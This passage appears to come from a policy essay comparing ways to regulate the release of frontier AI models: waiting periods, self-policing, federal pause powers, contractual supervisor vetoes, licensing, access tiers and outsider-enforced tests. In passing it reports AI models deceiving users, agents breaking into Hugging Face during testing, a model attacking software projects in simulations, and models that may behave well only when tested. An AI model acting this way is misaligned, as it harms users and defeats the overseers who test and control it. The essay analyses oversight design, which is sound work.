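A waiting period is therefore useful only if developers can't start it early. A regulator could start it when the developer hands over a nearly finished model. The developer could then improve the safeguards but not retrain the model, and the regulator would test the changed safeguards again. The US framework reportedly calls for a version as close to the launch version as possible, which would partly meet these conditions.

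Time alone does not make a model safer. GPT-6.1 Astra was the later model and deceived users more. Astra needed stronger safeguards because it was so capable, which Qi overlooks by treating quality and safety as the same thing.

The same paper is much more favourable to voluntary commitments. Developers that make credible promises can delay release until 2.40, and society does almost as well as under the best possible standard. If the promises are not credible, developers ignore them and release at 0.38. Qi calls a promise credible if others can see a breach and the breach triggers a punishment, and in the proof such a promise makes an early release impossible. Somebody would have to enforce a promise like this, and Qi does not say who.

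Qi ranks a minimum quality standard highest because it directly controls what developers may release. The regulator has to choose the right level, however, because a standard that is too high also does harm. Qi presents the EU AI Act as a real example of such a standard, but the Act sets no passing score.

### Letting companies police themselves

President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" when they signed the September accord, and promised never to stifle the technology. The Associated Press reported that Trump sees AI as a race with China that has no second place. On this view, regulation would slow American companies while Chinese ones continued, and the developers understand their systems well enough to manage the risks. The administration could point to OpenAI, which had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra the day before without being ordered to. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser,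 said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, replied that developers make unsafe decisions because they are racing, and that the public suffers the consequences. Pascal wants legal liability and regulation. In the game above, both developers can release too early even if neither is reckless, so appointing responsible executives does not solve the problem.

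The administration's conduct also weakens its case. In June it shut down Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which it would have had no reason to do if it trusted the companies to regulate themselves.

The China argument is harder to answer, because American law does not bind Chinese developers. Fortune reported that some experts favour an agreement modelled on nuclear arms control, with each side verifying the other's restraint. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests it may be good to start with domestic rules. Amodei argues that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China by other means, such as export controls on chips. But if a domestic rule delayed American developers by longer than the country's lead, developers outside the rule would have the most capable models.

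### A federal power to pause training

Amodei supported transparency laws in 2025 and wrote in June 2026 that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation". According to The Decoder, Anthropic then proposed a federal agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as aviation regulators inspect aircraft before they fly.

In November he went further and proposed that the government be able to stop training. According to Johnson, he suggested that Congress let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name, decide when a pause is warranted. He rejects a general halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

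Regulators have good reason to intervene before release, because acting only at launch would be too late to prevent some harms. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, and thieves could steal a model's weights before any customer has used it.

He wants the federal rules to work alongside other controls. He would leave states free to set stricter rules in most areas, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Companies should also remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the regulations. Qi's example supports combining liability with a standard. A charge equal to the harm a system causes moves the release from 0.38 to 0.78, far short of 2.64, because each developer still wants to be first.

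Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) objects to letting Amodei set the terms. When he called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company benefits from a rule that slows everyone equally, because its rivals have less chance to catch up. The objection is a good reason for Congress to write its own rules rather than copy Anthropic's draft, but it is not a reason to reject the power to order pauses, because a government agency would hold that power.

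Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability but criticises Anthropic for racing while asking for restraint. In Mowshowitz's view, the company pushes others to go faster by competing for the lead, and even its safety standards are far too low. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company not in the lead can still set an example, though with less influence.

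The June shutdown is the best argument against a federal power to pause. Officials acted on a single report and gave Anthropic few reasons. If they could stop training in the same way, a company could lose months of work because of a mistake. For that reason, Amodei wants a legally defined process. That process would have to specify what evidence justifies a pause, and developers and regulators have not agreed on that.

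### A veto by contract

Rosenbacke and colleagues would give an outsider the power to stop a developer without waiting for Congress. Each laboratory would sign a contract admitting a team of supervisors with an employee's access. All the laboratories would pay into a common fund for their salaries, so no supervisor would depend on the company under supervision. The team could stop three kinds of action:

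- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting AI agents work outside a sandbox

A supervisor would take a concern first to a named senior person at the laboratory, then to its board, and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The contract would set out what evidence a stop requires and how long it lasts, and give the laboratory the right to a fast appeal. In an emergency, the supervisor could impose a short stop, which only the independent body could extend. Someone would also review the supervisor's decisions not to act.

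The stops on training and release would take effect only after a set number of laboratories had signed. This deals with part of the competition problem, because no laboratory has to wait while other signatories carry on. There is a precedent in banking, where self-imposed control came before legislation. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, inspected its members when rumours spread and could suspend or expel them.

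A contract is weakest when a laboratory has the most to gain by breaking it. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a company facing a costly stop could withdraw, restructure or move its work abroad. They suggest that investors, insurers and cloud providers should deal only with supervised laboratories. That would put pressure on a company that needs outside money or computing power, but their proposal ultimately relies on a law to bind laboratories that won't agree to supervision.

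A supervisor may also fail to use its power. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and had broad authority over it, but never used its strongest measure before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A supervisor inside an AI company would face the same temptation to wait for more evidence, with less experience to guide it. (Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in such schemes.)

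### Licensing before release

Under a licensing system, a developer needs a regulator's approval to release a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how governments could build such a system gradually. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval before starting a run. At release, the regulator would review independent test results and could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

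Regulators already approve rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments in advance. Belfield argues that a review would add little to the cost of a months-long training run that only a few companies can afford. Governments could enforce the rules by denying advanced chips to companies that refuse to comply.

A licence also reverses the burden of proof. Today a developer can release a model when the evidence is unclear, but under licensing it would have to convince the regulator first.

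Aviation, Anthropic's preferred comparison, shows how such a system can fail. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX. The regulator let Boeing check its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people. An AI regulator with few experts of its own would face similar pressure to rely on the developer.

The Food and Drug Administration is a more encouraging example. Rost rated its regulation of medical devices strong on accountability because it reviews evidence publicly and can recall products. But the agency has dealt mostly with narrow AI systems, whereas a regulator of frontier models would have to license systems that may detect a test and behave well only during it. Supporters of licensing can fairly reply that developers release their models despite the same uncertainty.

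Belfield would require approval for training runs above a threshold of computing power, since officials can measure computing power before the model exists. Better algorithms, or methods of training across many small data centres, would let dangerous models fall below the threshold. Belfield accepts that the scheme would then make much less sense.

### Who gets through the gate

Any restriction favours those who are given access. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI objected to the government's handling of GPT-5.6 because it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders". Large companies and government agencies are the easiest partners to vet, so they tend to get access first, as large companies did when Anthropic chose partners for Mythos Preview. Government control of access adds a political danger, because officials could use it to reward allies.

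Supporters of regulation often reply that their rules would cover only the largest developers. Anthropic's June proposal would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and meet a financial test, such as more than $500 million in AI revenue. This would spare small developers the cost of compliance, but small users would still have to wait for large developers' models.

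A better approach is for the gatekeeper to publish the criteria for each tier, admit anyone who meets them, and set a date for general release that it can postpone only by giving reasons. Anthropic's October rules, which let individual researchers apply for its lower security tier, are a step in this direction. But if thousands of serious flaws remain unpatched on that date, the gatekeeper must either postpone access again or give attackers the tool.

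Restrictions can also reduce competition among developers, since large companies can absorb the cost of oversight more easily. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest lighter rules for less capable models and shared supervisors, which would reduce this advantage but not eliminate it. In Qi's model, less competition improves safety because a developer with fewer rivals waits longer. But many opponents of gates worry about the political and economic power that the remaining companies would gain, which Qi's measure of welfare leaves out.

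### Tests the developer sets and an outsider enforces

In some arrangements, the developer writes the test because it knows the model best, and an outsider with less to lose makes sure the developer follows the result. SB 53 works this way, with the attorney general as the enforcer. The September accord also has companies set internal standards for auditors to check, but it has no penalties.

Outside enforcement can make promises to delay more reliable. If it raises the chance of detecting a breach from one in four to three in four, the minimum weight that developers must put on the next round to keep an agreement falls from 0.67 to 0.40. Even developers who think the current round may well be decisive could then keep the agreement.

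An external body can enforce only the tests that exist, though. One limited to OpenAI's honeypot test would have approved the behaviour of GPT-6 Astra, which later attacked software projects in the UK institute's simulations. OpenAI's own evaluations did reveal the problem with GPT-6.1. An external body could have made the company act on the results even if its chief executive had wanted to launch, but only if OpenAI had set a pass mark beforehand.

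A developer that expects strict enforcement also has a reason to write an easy test, or to weaken its test when a launch is near. A law could prevent late weakening by applying the weaker test only to models whose training begins after the change. A company that had promised 1,000 hours of outside testing then could not cut that to 500 the day before a release. A regulator could prevent tests that are easy from the start by setting a minimum and letting developers exceed it. The EU comes closest to this, because the Commission can judge a developer's framework against the AI Act and make a promise binding.

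The outsider should also be able to add its own tests and hold the release until they are finished. The UK institute published its results on Astra 25 days after the launch. If it began work on launch day, its tests would have fitted within the 30 days that the US executive order allows for government review.
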